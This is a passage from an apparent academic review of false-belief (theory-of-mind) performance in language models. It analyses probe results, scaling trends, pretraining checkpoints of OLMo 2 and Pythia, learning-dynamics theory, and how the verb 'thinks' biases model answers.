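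| Change | Example | Protagonist probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the statement | fragments in several languages | generally lower |
| A second statement from another story | "The water valve is closed." | lower in all the Llama-2 models |
| A time phrase | "In the end, Noor believes ..." | generally lower |
| The character's first belief, added to the story | "Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk." | higher |

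The Pythia models showed similar patterns. The oracle probes hardly reacted, and even the irrelevant statement only brought them down to around 95%.

Adding "In the end" didn't make Noor's belief easier to decode, although it should have helped, since it makes clear to a human reader which moment the statement refers to. If Noor sees the swap, she thinks the milk is oat at the start of the story and almond at the end, so without the phrase the statement could refer to either moment. (Bortoletto and colleagues give an example in which the two milks seem to have changed places.) The only change that did help adds a sentence almost identical to one of the two test statements, and a probe might benefit from that repetition without the model having a better grasp of Noor's view.

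The irrelevant statement is a harder test than it looks. In the printed example it comes last, and the researchers read the activations at the final token, so the probe has to recover a judgement about Noor from the end of a sentence about a valve. The oracle probes did this, so the difficulty isn't just distance from the relevant statement, and the protagonist information does seem to be more fragile. But the oracle label is easier in the first place, so one would expect the irrelevant statement to affect it less. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether representations of other people's beliefs are especially fragile or whether any label that combines two facts would be.

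### Answers from the same models

If the early-competence view described these models, some of them should represent a character's belief but still answer with what is actually true. Llama-2-13B might be one such model. Its protagonist probe reached about 80%, but when Bortoletto and colleagues gave it the two-option question about what Noor believes, it got only 44% of the false-belief versions right. The full results for the base models suggest a different explanation. The last column gives the percentage of stories for which a model got both versions right.

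| Base model | Training tokens | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 300 billion | 41% | 41% | 37% |
| Pythia-410M | 300 billion | 48% | 45% | 45% |
| Pythia-1B | 300 billion | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 300 billion | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Pythia-12B | 300 billion | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 trillion | 52% | 44% | 35% |
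| Llama-2-70B | 2 trillion | 90% | 87% | 78% |

Four models scored exactly 44% in all three columns, probably because they chose the same option letter every time. That would produce these scores if the correct letter was the same in both versions of each story and matched the models' choice in 44% of stories. The tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, which scored 56%, 56% and 55%, seems to have done the same with the other letter. Answers chosen this way don't show whether a model can track beliefs or follow the stories at all.

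Llama-2-13B did little better, with 52% on the true-belief versions. A child with a hidden understanding of belief should get the true-belief story right and the false-belief story wrong, as Mistral usually did. A model that fails both has a more general problem, most likely with the multiple-choice format. The gap between its probe results and its answers is therefore not evidence that a bias towards reality is hiding its understanding of belief. Among the base models, only Llama-2-70B answered well, and it had no special difficulty with false beliefs.

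### Size and accuracy in 41 models

The story-completion method avoids option letters, so it is a better way to compare base models. Trott and colleagues applied it to the stories about Sean and his book in their 2026 survey of 41 models from five families (Pythia, OLMo 2, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5). The 14 models that were sensitive to the character's knowledge all shifted in the right direction, towards the object's new location when he had seen the move.

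Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard error of two points. Instruction tuning made no reliable difference after controlling for size. Size, tuning and the number of training tokens together explained 44% of the variation between models. The larger models' log-odds also followed people's choices more closely from passage to passage. The log-odds from the model that matched people best, a tuned version of OLMo 2 13B, accounted for 26% of the variation in human responses.

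The eight-point figure is probably less certain than its standard error suggests, because the regression treats the 41 models as independent. Many are base and tuned versions of the same network, and Trott and colleagues found that models from one family behave alike. Differences between families could also be mistaken for an effect of size, since the families don't cover the same range of sizes.

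The rise doesn't seem to continue. OLMo 2 13B had the best score, 74.5%, although the sample included a model from the same family with 32 billion parameters. Trott and colleagues also ran seven larger models from outside the main sample, including versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, compared with about a third of the main sample. Yet their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, below both OLMo 2 13B and the human baseline of 82.7%. Larger models seem to be more reliably sensitive to belief but not always more accurate, perhaps partly because the word "thinks" influences their answers more.

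Probe accuracy and answer accuracy thus both increase with size, at least up to a point. We can't tell from these studies which increases first, because the probes used BigToM, the completions used the Sean stories, and Pythia is the only model family in both. Training protagonist probes on the Sean passages in all 41 models would show which increases first in finished models, and would also remove the phrase "does not see" as a cue.

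### What a large model may compute

A probe detects information without explaining how the model produced it. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism, worked out mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. According to their account, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and at the word "beer" it stores the marks for Bob, the bottle and beer together. When a question asks what Bob believes the bottle contains, copies of the marks for Bob and the bottle reach the final token. Attention matches these copies with the stored marks and retrieves the mark for beer, which a second lookup uses to fetch the word "beer". If the story says that one character can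 see the other's actions, a further lookup brings in information about the character she observed. To test the account, the researchers copied activations from one run of the model into another. In one case the original answer was "coffee" and the answer in the other run was "tea", but copying the mark changed the output to "beer", as the account predicted. They ran such tests on 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. All three models in the study were tuned, had at least 14 billion parameters and performed well on the task, so the results don't show at what size the mechanism appears.

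A link between a character, an object and the object's state closely resembles registration, the relation that minimal theory of mind uses in place of belief. Prakash and colleagues don't make this comparison, and their stories can't test it, because a character who hasn't seen what went into a cup is ignorant rather than mistaken, and the right answer is "unknown". They report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, where characters hold false beliefs, but registration would be enough there too.

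The account also raises a problem for probes that read only the final token. If a model stores information at the words of the story and retrieves it when a question arrives, the last token of a bare statement may hold little of what the model could retrieve. A low protagonist score would then reflect where and when the researchers probed. Pythia-12B might track more than its 60% suggests, although its answers give no evidence of this. Probes at several positions in the story, before and after a question about the character, would show whether small models lack the information or only fail to carry it to the final token.

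## The order and pace of change during pretraining

To find out what a model learns first, researchers have to give it the same test at many checkpoints. The two studies that have done this with the stories about Sean and his book measured the models' answers, not their activations. Nobody seems to have published belief probes trained at successive checkpoints, so we don't know whether a model's activations represent a character's belief before its answers depend on that belief. The answers give some evidence about what models learn first and whether the change is abrupt.

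### Grammar long before false belief

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared OLMo 2's progress on false-belief stories with its progress on grammar. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They report that OLMo 2 got more than 80% of the pairs right after 0.05% of its training tokens, but rose above chance on the false-belief task only after 12.5%.

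The paper gives the delay between grammar and false-belief answers as about 25 times, but its percentages imply 250 times. The appendix implies a third ratio. There, the model with 7 billion parameters reaches 80% on grammar within 25 billion tokens, and its false-belief answers settle above chance after at least 300 billion, which is 12 times as many. The most likely explanation for the 250 is a misplaced decimal point, with 0.5% of training printed as 0.05%. The later percentage, 12.5%, is 25 times 0.5%, and 0.5% of the model's 3.9 trillion training tokens is about 20 billion, which is consistent with the appendix's figure for grammar.

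The exact ratio matters little, because the two milestones are not equally demanding. At the end of pretraining, the 7B model answered 110 of the 192 false-belief and true-belief passages correctly, or 57%. Random guessing on 192 independent passages would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so the model was barely above chance. Its grammar scores stayed high after rising, while its scores on the passages fluctuated.

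Grammar comes first, as the language view would suggest, but this order is compatible with every other view too, since a model can't follow a story it can't parse. The language view's narrower prediction is about sentences that report what someone said or thought, and an average over BLiMP's 67 grammatical phenomena doesn't test it.

### More text helps only if the model is large enough

Rivière and colleagues tested three OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four Pythia models, with between 14 million and 12 billion. The OLMo 2 models were trained on between 3.9 and 5 trillion tokens, and the Pythia models on 299 billion. All four Pythia models stayed at chance overall. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, even though it was trained on 13 times as much text. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, and they did so in the later part of pretraining.

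In a regression on all the checkpoints, size also helped more when the model had seen more tokens. The estimated effect is small. For a model one standard deviation larger than average, each standard deviation of extra tokens raised the odds of a correct answer by about 7% more than it did for an average-sized model. This estimate is less certain than its small standard error suggests, because the thousands of answers come from only seven training runs.

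Insufficient training is a plausible reason for Pythia's failure. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7B version of OLMo 2 needed at least 300 billion training tokens to stay above chance, almost exactly the number Pythia was trained on. But the two families also differ in their training text and design. A better test would compare Pythia-12B with the 13B version of OLMo 2 at its checkpoint near 300 billion tokens. If the two models gave similar answers, the amount of training would better explain the later difference between them.

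The two studies seem to disagree about timing. Rivière and colleagues say that success comes relatively late in pretraining, whereas 12.5% of the way through sounds early. Part of the disagreement arises because Rivière and colleagues spaced their checkpoints logarithmically. On a logarithmic axis from 1 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens, the 12.5% point lies three quarters of the way along.

### Naming the real location first

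Pythia-12B was at chance overall, but its accuracy across checkpoints averaged 34% on false-belief stories and 64% on true-belief stories. It therefore tended to favour the object's real location, whether or not the character knew about the move. Pythia-1B averaged 49% and 53%, so it barely showed this tendency.

A prediction derived from theory-theory is that a model should name the real location for a while before it starts to answer by belief. The stories with an implicit cue ("Sean goes to get the book from the") test this best, because they don't contain the word "thinks", which affects the answers. The table shows how often each OLMo 2 model named the start location in these stories at the end of pretraining. That answer is correct in the first column and an error in the second. Both columns are calculated from the accuracies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report.

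| OLMo 2 model | Start location named when Sean missed the move | Start location named when he watched it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 23% | 2 |
| 7B | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 13B | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| 32B | 83% | 25% | 58 |

The 7B model named the real location in 94 of the 96 passages. It can't have been repeating the last location mentioned, because that would have given 50% in both columns. The two largest models' answers clearly depended on what Sean knew.

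Checkpoints of the 13B model suggest that a single model can move from one pattern to the other. In Rivière and colleagues' data, the model averaged 30% on implicit false-belief stories and 78% on the matched true-belief stories over pretraining. By the last checkpoint, its false-belief score had risen slightly above 50%. The averages weight early training heavily because the checkpoints are logarithmically spaced, but they still imply that the model answered based on reality for a long period.

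This is the best evidence so far for the order that theory-theory predicts. It counts against a simple version of the language view, on which scores rise steadily from chance as a model trains on more text. The 7B model's false-belief performance got worse during training. The two larger OLMo 2 models did better with the explicit cue than the implicit one, which does fit the language view, and the 13B model averaged 68% on explicit false-belief stories. But the explicit cue, "thinks", also draws models towards the start location when the character has watched the move, so success with it is weak evidence that they understand belief.

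### Where the object is and who put it there

A model might name the real location because it has a situation model and ignores Sean's view of it, or for some shallower reason, such as a preference for places that things move to. To distinguish these, Rivière and colleagues added questions about the facts to the same 192 passages. Two asked where the object was at the start and at the end of the story, and two asked who had put it in its first location and who had moved it to the second. Each question was an unfinished sentence, such as "The person who moved the shovel to the van was".

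The 13B model improved earlier on both location questions than on the false-belief stories, and it reached higher scores on the location questions. A bias toward answering with the final location can't explain this, because it would produce wrong answers about the starting location. The model therefore seems to have tracked both locations while it was still getting many belief questions wrong.

The timing evidence has a weakness, however. The question about the start read "At the start of the story, John put the shovel in the", which closely resembles a sentence in the passage, so a model could complete it by copying the word that followed similar words earlier. Rivière and colleagues also tried a version that avoids this, "At the start of the story, the book was in", and got consistent results, but only at the final checkpoint. They didn't show that the model could answer this version before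 it passed false-belief stories.

On the questions about people, the 13B model correctly identified who had moved the object but not who had first put it down. In the story about Sean, it would tend to answer "Anna" to both questions. Rivière and colleagues count the answer about who moved the object as a success. They take the other answer as a sign that the model represents the situation incoherently, because Sean is the character whose belief it tracks best. The model favored the second character throughout pretraining, and still did at the final checkpoint when both questions used the verb "put".

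But a respondent who always says "Anna" gets every question about the mover right and every question about the first character wrong, so the model's success with the mover may show no more understanding than its failure with Sean. The wording of the question could be partly responsible for the errors about Sean. He comes back into the room just before the question, and a writer who meant him would more naturally write "Sean" or "he" than "the person who put the book in the box". After that phrase, a reader might expect someone else's name. Questions like "Did Sean or Anna put the book in the box first?", with the order of the names balanced, would test whether the model lacks the information.

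If the model lacks information about who placed the object, its false-belief answers are harder to interpret. Sean's belief about the book depends on his having put it in the box, and even a simple tracking system has to link Sean, the book and the box. A model without this link might predict where he will look from someone leaving and coming back. If the model has the information but the question fails to elicit it, the case is closer to the early-competence view. Training a probe to detect who placed the object would help distinguish these possibilities.

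### The closest evidence from inside a model

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying belief representations across checkpoints. They built a system of AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, that proposes and carries out experiments on language models. In one experiment, the agents gave Pythia-1B a sentence that attributes a false belief to someone, such as that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The model then had to complete a sentence about either where James thinks the final is (Los Angeles) or where it really is (New Jersey).

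Pythia-1B reported the belief well by 2,000 training steps, or about 4 billion tokens. Its ability to give the fact despite the stated belief developed later and more gradually. This seems to reverse the order in the Sean stories. However, Los Angeles is the only place the prompt mentions, so the model can report James's belief by copying the name. To give the fact, it has to recall something from its training instead of copying.

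In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) show how much copying can matter. They asked a three-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another believes about the colour of a cup. The model scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two. A model can therefore learn to answer an easy question about belief before a hard question about facts, and the order may depend more on how difficult the questions are than on whether they are about minds.

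Wang and colleagues' results also show why a small finished model can't be treated as an early checkpoint of a larger one. The finished Pythia-410M gave the fact 85% of the time but reported the belief only 46% of the time. Pythia-1B, by contrast, became good at reporting the belief before it became good at giving the fact.

The agents switched off selected attention heads in Pythia-1B, by setting their output to zero, to find out which ones these answers depend on. In the finished model, switching off one head in an early layer reduced accuracy on the belief sentences from 86% to 34%. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the reality sentences from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief sentences to 100%. The agents then switched off the same heads at earlier checkpoints. Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads develop together with the abilities they support.

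For the belief sentences, this conclusion seems doubtful. The model already completed them well at 2,000 steps, yet the effect of switching off the head kept growing afterwards. Other parts of the network probably contributed more to the completions early in training. A study of the answers alone would miss this change in mechanism, because the answers stayed much the same.

Steele and colleagues' method could be used on the OLMo 2 checkpoints. They copied small parts of the activations from one run to another and found that one part holds a value, such as "blue", whether it is what a character believes or what is true. Another part, active when the question arrives, selects whether the model outputs the believed value or the true one. They found both parts in the finished OLMo 2 7B, whose checkpoints are public. It would favour early competence if the selecting part already worked at checkpoints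 where the model still gave the true value. Hidden competence would be less likely if that part formed only when the answers changed.

### How a steady change can look sudden

Rivière and colleagues report sudden changes in the 13B model's accuracy towards the end of pretraining. Accuracy can change suddenly even when the log-odds change gradually, because an answer flips as soon as its log-odds cross zero.

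Suppose that a model's log-odds on false-belief stories vary from passage to passage, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over five evenly spaced checkpoints, their mean rises steadily from −1 to +1. Accuracy is the share of passages above zero,

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{mean log-odds}}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The last column shows the strict score, on the assumption that the explicit and implicit cues are equally hard and that errors on one are unrelated to errors on the other.

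| Checkpoint | Mean log-odds | Accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 16% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | +0.5 | 84% | 71% |
| 5 | +1.0 | 98% | 96% |

The log-odds rise by the same amount at each step, but accuracy gains 14 points in the first step and 34 in the second. Strict accuracy stays near zero for longer and then gains 46 points in a single step. The more alike the passages are, the sharper the rise. If the standard deviation across passages were 0.25, accuracy would go from 2% to 98% between the second and fourth checkpoints. The log-odds for variants of the same Sean scenario may well cross zero together.

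The same point has come up in a wider debate about large models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called many abilities "emergent", meaning that smaller models lack them, larger ones have them, and nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear when researchers give credit for partial progress.

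Some sudden changes are real by that standard. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen and colleagues followed models that learn by filling in missing words. Early in training, some attention heads began to follow grammatical relations within a short period, and the models' prediction error dropped abruptly at the same time. Prediction error is a continuous measure, so the drop can't be the result of a pass mark. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a sudden change is an artefact of scoring.

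Too few measurements can also make a change look sudden. Steele and colleagues say that the ability to work out a belief from what a character saw "emerges sharply" between three and seven billion parameters. But they compared open models at only those two sizes, and any improvement between two points looks like a single step. They could follow the change within one model family, Qwen2.5. The smaller Qwen2.5 model was already right 87% of the time, but it failed their standard because its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on the order of events. Testing models of intermediate size could show whether that difference shrinks gradually.

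### The late shift in the 13B model

The threshold doesn't fully explain the results for OLMo 2 13B, because Rivière and colleagues also report sudden shifts in its log-odds late in pretraining. The logarithmic spacing of their checkpoints may partly explain these shifts. Suppose the log-odds rise steadily by 0.4 per trillion tokens, and researchers test the model after 0.625, 1.25, 2.5 and 5 trillion. The log-odds would be 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, so each increase would be twice as large as the last. On a graph with a logarithmic token axis, most of the change would seem to happen at the end. The evenly spaced checkpoints that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used are better for judging whether the late shift was abrupt.

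It is also unclear whether the model became more sensitive to Sean's belief. Accuracy rose suddenly on false-belief stories with an implicit cue, but at about the same time it fell on true-belief stories with an explicit cue. Both changes are towards the start location, so a general shift in that direction could have caused them both.

For example, suppose the mean log-odds are −0.5 in the false-belief stories and −1.5 in the matched true-belief stories. The model mostly names the real location in both, but the difference of 1 means that it is already sensitive to what Sean knows. If both values then rise by 1, to +0.5 and −0.5, most answers are correct in both conditions. Accuracy on the false-belief stories has jumped, while the difference between the conditions has stayed the same.

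These numbers are invented, but the pattern is possible. The 13B model was clearly sensitive to belief by the end of pretraining, and its sensitivity may have grown long before the late shift made it visible in the answers. That would fit the early-competence view better than theory-theory. If the difference between the conditions grew suddenly, the late shift would look more like a new ability emerging. Rivière and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could plot this difference for each checkpoint without running the models again.

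### One training run per model

Each OLMo 2 model in these studies is also a single training run, so following one is rather like following one child. When Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested every available pretraining checkpoint of the 7B model, its scores varied considerably from one to the next. Some variation is expected when many passages have log-odds close to zero, so a jump between neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence unless later checkpoints stay at the new level.

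Training runs also differ depending on the seed, a number that determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order in which it goes through its text. Rosie Zhao, Naomi Saphra and Sham Kakade studied the effect of seeds in *Distributional scaling laws for emergent capabilities* (2024), using small models and artificial tasks. Some runs learned a task well and others hardly learned it at all, and the share of successful runs grew gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could easily have mistaken this gradual change in the odds of success for a sudden breakthrough.

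The contrast between OLMo 2's 7B and 13B models could have a similar cause. The 7B model named the real location almost every time, while the 13B model answered about half the false-belief stories according to the character's belief, but another 7B run might have produced more belief-based answers. Repeating such runs is expensive. The PolyPythias project has released Pythia models trained from several seeds, but only up to 410 million parameters, which is probably too small for these stories.

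### Stage-like learning without a change of theory

Suppose better data confirmed that models learn facts first, then go through a period of answering based on reality, then change fairly quickly to answering based on belief. Theory-theory would predict much of this pattern, but so might an account on which the model only adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) showed that reducing errors in this way can produce abrupt changes in a consistent order.

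They studied networks with two layers of adjustable weights and no nonlinear step between them. Such a network can compute only weighted sums, which makes it simple enough to solve its learning exactly. The training data contain several independent patterns that link inputs to outputs, and each has a strength $s$. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start out very small, the strength $a$ with which the network has learned a pattern changes according to

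$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Starting from a small value $a_0$, the solution is

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

This curve is S-shaped. Learning starts slowly because the effect of a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other, and at first both are close to zero. As both grow, a change to either has a larger effect, so learning speeds up. It slows again as $a$ approaches $s$, because little error remains. A network with only one layer has no slow start, and all the patterns reach half their final strength at the same time.

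Take one pattern with $s = 3$ and another with $s = 1$, and set $a_0 = 0.001$ and $\tau = 1$. The formula gives the times at which the network has learned each pattern to 10%, 50% and 90% of its final strength:

| Pattern | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ($s = 3$) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Weak ($s = 1$) | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

By the time the network has learned 90% of the strong pattern, it has learned only 3% of the weak one. It would seem to learn in two stages with a pause between them, although the learning rule and the data stay the same.

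A similar process could explain the order in the Sean stories. Characters in ordinary text usually know where their things are, so the rule that people go to where an object is will nearly always predict the next word correctly. The rule that people go to where they last saw it makes a different prediction only in the rarer passages where someone is mistaken. A learner that picks up strong patterns first would answer according to reality for a long time, and would be systematically wrong about Sean, before it learned the exception. Saxe and colleagues mention a similar temporary error in children, who may say worms have bones although nobody has taught them this, and show that their networks also make false generalisations that later disappear.

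OLMo 2 is far more complicated than these networks, and nobody has measured how strong either rule is in its training text, so the result doesn't explain what happened in OLMo 2. It does show that a stage-like curve and the appearance of facts before beliefs aren't enough to establish a change of theory. A defender of theory-theory could reply that gradient descent may be how a network acquires a new theory, just as some process in the brain must be how a child does. That seems right, but then the case for a new theory has to rest on something other than the learning curve.

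Researchers could train small models on text with many stories about moved objects and very few about misleading containers, then test whether success with the first kind soon carries over to the second. Even if it did, there would be room for argument about whether the models had acquired the concept of belief, because items that share a pattern also improve together in the networks that Saxe and colleagues studied. It is hard to say how learning a pattern common to all kinds of mistaken belief would differ from acquiring that concept.

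## Why larger models do worse when the character knows the truth

By the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 13B completes 94% of the false-belief stories correctly when the last sentence is "Sean thinks the book is in the". When Sean has watched Anna move the book, it completes only 19% correctly. These true-belief stories should be easier, because the right answer is where the book is. The low score casts doubt on the high one, because the model may have learned only that "thinks" tends to introduce something untrue, rather than anything about mistaken beliefs.

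### What one word does to the scores

Kouwenhoven and colleagues give the accuracy of four OLMo 2 models at the last pretraining checkpoint. Each figure comes from 48 stories.

| OLMo 2 model | False belief, implicit cue | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, implicit cue | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | .250 | .292 | .771 | .750 |
| 7B | .042 | .562 | 1.00 | .688 |
| 13B | .542 | .938 | .896 | .188 |
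| 32B | .833 | .979 | .750 | .354 |

The word makes little difference to the smallest model. In the other three, it raises false-belief accuracy and lowers true-belief accuracy, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues call a cross-over. A preference for the first or last location mentioned can't explain the cross-over, because the stories balance the order of mention.

They found the same cross-over in a regression on 17 models from six families. Replacing "thinks" with an implicit cue lowered the log odds of a correct answer by 1.11. In true-belief stories, a further term added 2.07, for a net gain of 0.96. If the first figure describes false-belief stories, as seems likely from the way they interpret it, the change cut the odds of a correct answer to about a third in those stories and multiplied them by about 2.6 in true-belief stories. The loss and the gain are nearly the same size, as would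 be expected if "thinks" pushed answers towards the start location whatever the character had seen.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also report that larger models do better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. In OLMo 2, most of the decline comes from the explicit cue. With the implicit cue, the 32B model does about as well on true-belief stories as the 1B model, but with the explicit cue, "thinks", it scores less than half as much. Scores with the implicit cue still fall from 100% in the 7B model to 75% in the 32B model, probably because the 7B model nearly always named the real location, which guarantees a high score on true-belief stories, and the larger models did not.

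### Separating bias from sensitivity

Two calculations from these accuracies, neither of which is in the paper, help separate a general preference for one location from sensitivity to what Sean believes. The first is how often a model names the start location, averaged over stories where Sean missed the move and stories where he watched it. A model with no preference would name it 50% of the time. The second is how much more often the model names the start location when Sean missed the move than when he watched it. The earlier comparison included this difference only for the implicit cue.

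| OLMo 2 model | Start location named, implicit cue | Start location named, "thinks" | Difference made by belief, implicit cue | Difference made by belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24% | 27% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 7B | 2% | 44% | 4 points | 25 points |
| 13B | 32% | 88% | 44 points | 13 points |
| 32B | 54% | 81% | 58 points | 33 points |

The 7B model scored only 4% on implicit false-belief stories, but this doesn't show that it had no information about what Sean believed. When the cue is "thinks", its answers depend on what he saw. One explanation is that the model preferred the real location so strongly that a weak sensitivity to belief could hardly ever change an answer, and that "thinks" weakened this preference enough to reveal the sensitivity. Alternatively, the model may use its information about Sean only when the sentence is plainly about his belief.

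The 13B model has the opposite problem. With "thinks", it names the start location in 84 of 96 stories, so most of its 94% score on false-belief stories comes from a general preference for that location rather than sensitivity to Sean's belief. The 44-point difference with the implicit cue is much better evidence of sensitivity, even though the model's false-belief score there is only 54%.

Did "thinks" also make the 13B model less sensitive? The drop from 44 points to 13 suggests so, but a strong preference leaves little room for a difference. The model named the start location in 81% of the stories where Sean watched the move, so the difference could have been at most 19 points. To allow for this, suppose the log-odds of the two locations vary across stories in a normal distribution, with the same spread in both conditions. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations,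 is then

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{missed}}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{watched}})$$

where each $p$ is a rate of start-location answers and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the normal distribution back into a position on it. For the 32B model, $d$ is 1.64 with the implicit cue and 1.66 with "thinks". On this measure the word shifted its answers and left its sensitivity unchanged. For the 13B model $d$ falls from 1.36 to 0.65, so there may have been some real loss. These estimates are rough. If the 32B model had missed one more false-belief story with "thinks", its second figure would have been 1.36.

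### The word matters before the belief does

The cross-over develops during pretraining. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no clear change in it during mid-training, and post-training changes it but doesn't remove it. In the 13B model, it appeared together with the late shift towards the start location. The model averaged 50% on true-belief stories with "thinks" across all the checkpoints that Rivière and colleagues tested, well above its final score.

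The table compares models by the effects of "thinks" and of Sean's missing the move on the rate of start-location answers. Both effects are calculated from accuracies averaged over pretraining.

| Model | Effect of "thinks" | Effect of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 8 points | 2 points |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 points | −2 points |
| Pythia-12B | 10 points | −2 points |
| OLMo 2 1B | 7 points | 0 points |
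| OLMo 2 7B | 24 points | 6 points |
| OLMo 2 13B | 33 points | 13 points |

What Sean saw made practically no difference to the first four models' answers, but "thinks" moved the answers of all four towards the start location. A model can therefore respond to belief vocabulary without showing any sign of tracking belief. The 32B model showed signs of tracking belief even when the stories ended without a belief verb, with a 58-point difference under the implicit cue.

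Earlier success with the explicit cue gives the language view little support, because the word has this effect even without sensitivity to belief. The published data for the 13B checkpoints could answer the separate question of whether the word's effect comes first within a single training run.

The implicit stories also contain helpful words. Their true-belief versions say the character "watches" the move, and in one scenario that Kouwenhoven and colleagues print, the false-belief version says he "doesn't see" it. Some of the 58 points could come from those phrases.

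### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

Linguists call "know" a factive verb because a speaker who says "Sean knows the shop is shut" takes for granted that the shop is shut. "Think" is non-factive, so "Sean thinks the shop is shut" leaves this open. But a speaker who was sure that the shop was shut would normally say "knows", so choosing "thinks" hints that it may be open. Emmanuel Chemla called this kind of hint an anti-presupposition in 2008. Kouwenhoven and colleagues use it to explain the models' errors, as do Trott and colleagues.

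A base model predicts what a writer will put next, and the writer's choice of verb helps it do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the story alone makes it nine times as likely that Sean is right about the book as that he is wrong. Suppose also that writers are nine times as likely to use "thinks" about a mistaken character as about one who is right. These cancel, so a model that had learned both would give "box" and "basket" equal probabilities even though Sean watched the move. A model that had learned a slightly stronger association between "thinks" and being mistaken would wrongly answer "box". On this account, larger models do worse on these stories because they have learned more about how people use "thinks".

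Trott and colleagues estimated the effect of the cue separately for each of their 41 models and found that it grew with parameter count, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no such growth in their sample. Trott and colleagues' result may depend partly on extreme estimates. One model's coefficient was −11.67, meaning that "thinks" multiplied the odds of a start-location answer by more than 100,000. An estimate like that usually occurs when a model's answers under the two cues hardly overlap, and its exact size means little.

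People show the same bias. Trott and colleagues reanalysed the answers from the original human study and found a coefficient of −1.02, so "thinks" multiplied the odds that people would name the start location by about 2.8. The median model's coefficient was −1.08, and the human coefficient fell at the 49th percentile of the models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that adults also seem to find the true-belief stories slightly harder than the false-belief ones.

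Adults have both the bias and a concept of belief, so the bias doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept. But in adults the bias is small compared with the effect of what the character saw. Their overall accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to a difference of about 65 points between the two kinds of story, compared with 13 for OLMo 2 13B with "thinks". Trott and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the verb's connotation from how people use it, whereas tracking who believes what requires a situation model, which may be harder to learn from text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose that it is fair to credit a model with theory of mind only if it does equally well whatever the character knows. That standard seems too strict if adults don't quite meet it.

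They also suggest that models may have learned the typical plot of a false-belief test, in which someone always looks in the wrong place. Changing the verb or the story could help separate the two explanations. If the connotation of "thinks" is responsible, "assumes" should have a similar effect, and "knows" should push answers towards the real location. If the plot is responsible, the push towards the start location should weaken when the same events are told in an unfamiliar form.

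### Steering with a "think" vector

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether the word's effect has a direct counterpart in the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They ran the model on pairs of stories that differed only in whether the last sentence had the explicit or the implicit cue. They then averaged the differences between the paired activations at the last token to get what they call a "think" vector. While the model read other stories, they added this vector to its activations or subtracted it.

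A vector built from the story about wine might contain information about the garage and the fridge. They therefore left one scenario out each time, building the vector from 11 scenarios and testing it on the twelfth. It worked best in layers 10 to 12:

| Stories | Accuracy after adding the vector | Accuracy after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit cue | higher | lower |
| False belief, "thinks" | lower | lower |
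| True belief, implicit cue | lower | higher |
| True belief, "thinks" | about the same | higher |

With the implicit cue, adding the vector moved answers towards the start location in both kinds of story, and subtracting it moved them the other way. General damage to the model wouldn't have these opposite effects. Damage may explain the one exception, which is that adding the vector to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" lowered the score. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the addition was redundant and disruptive there.

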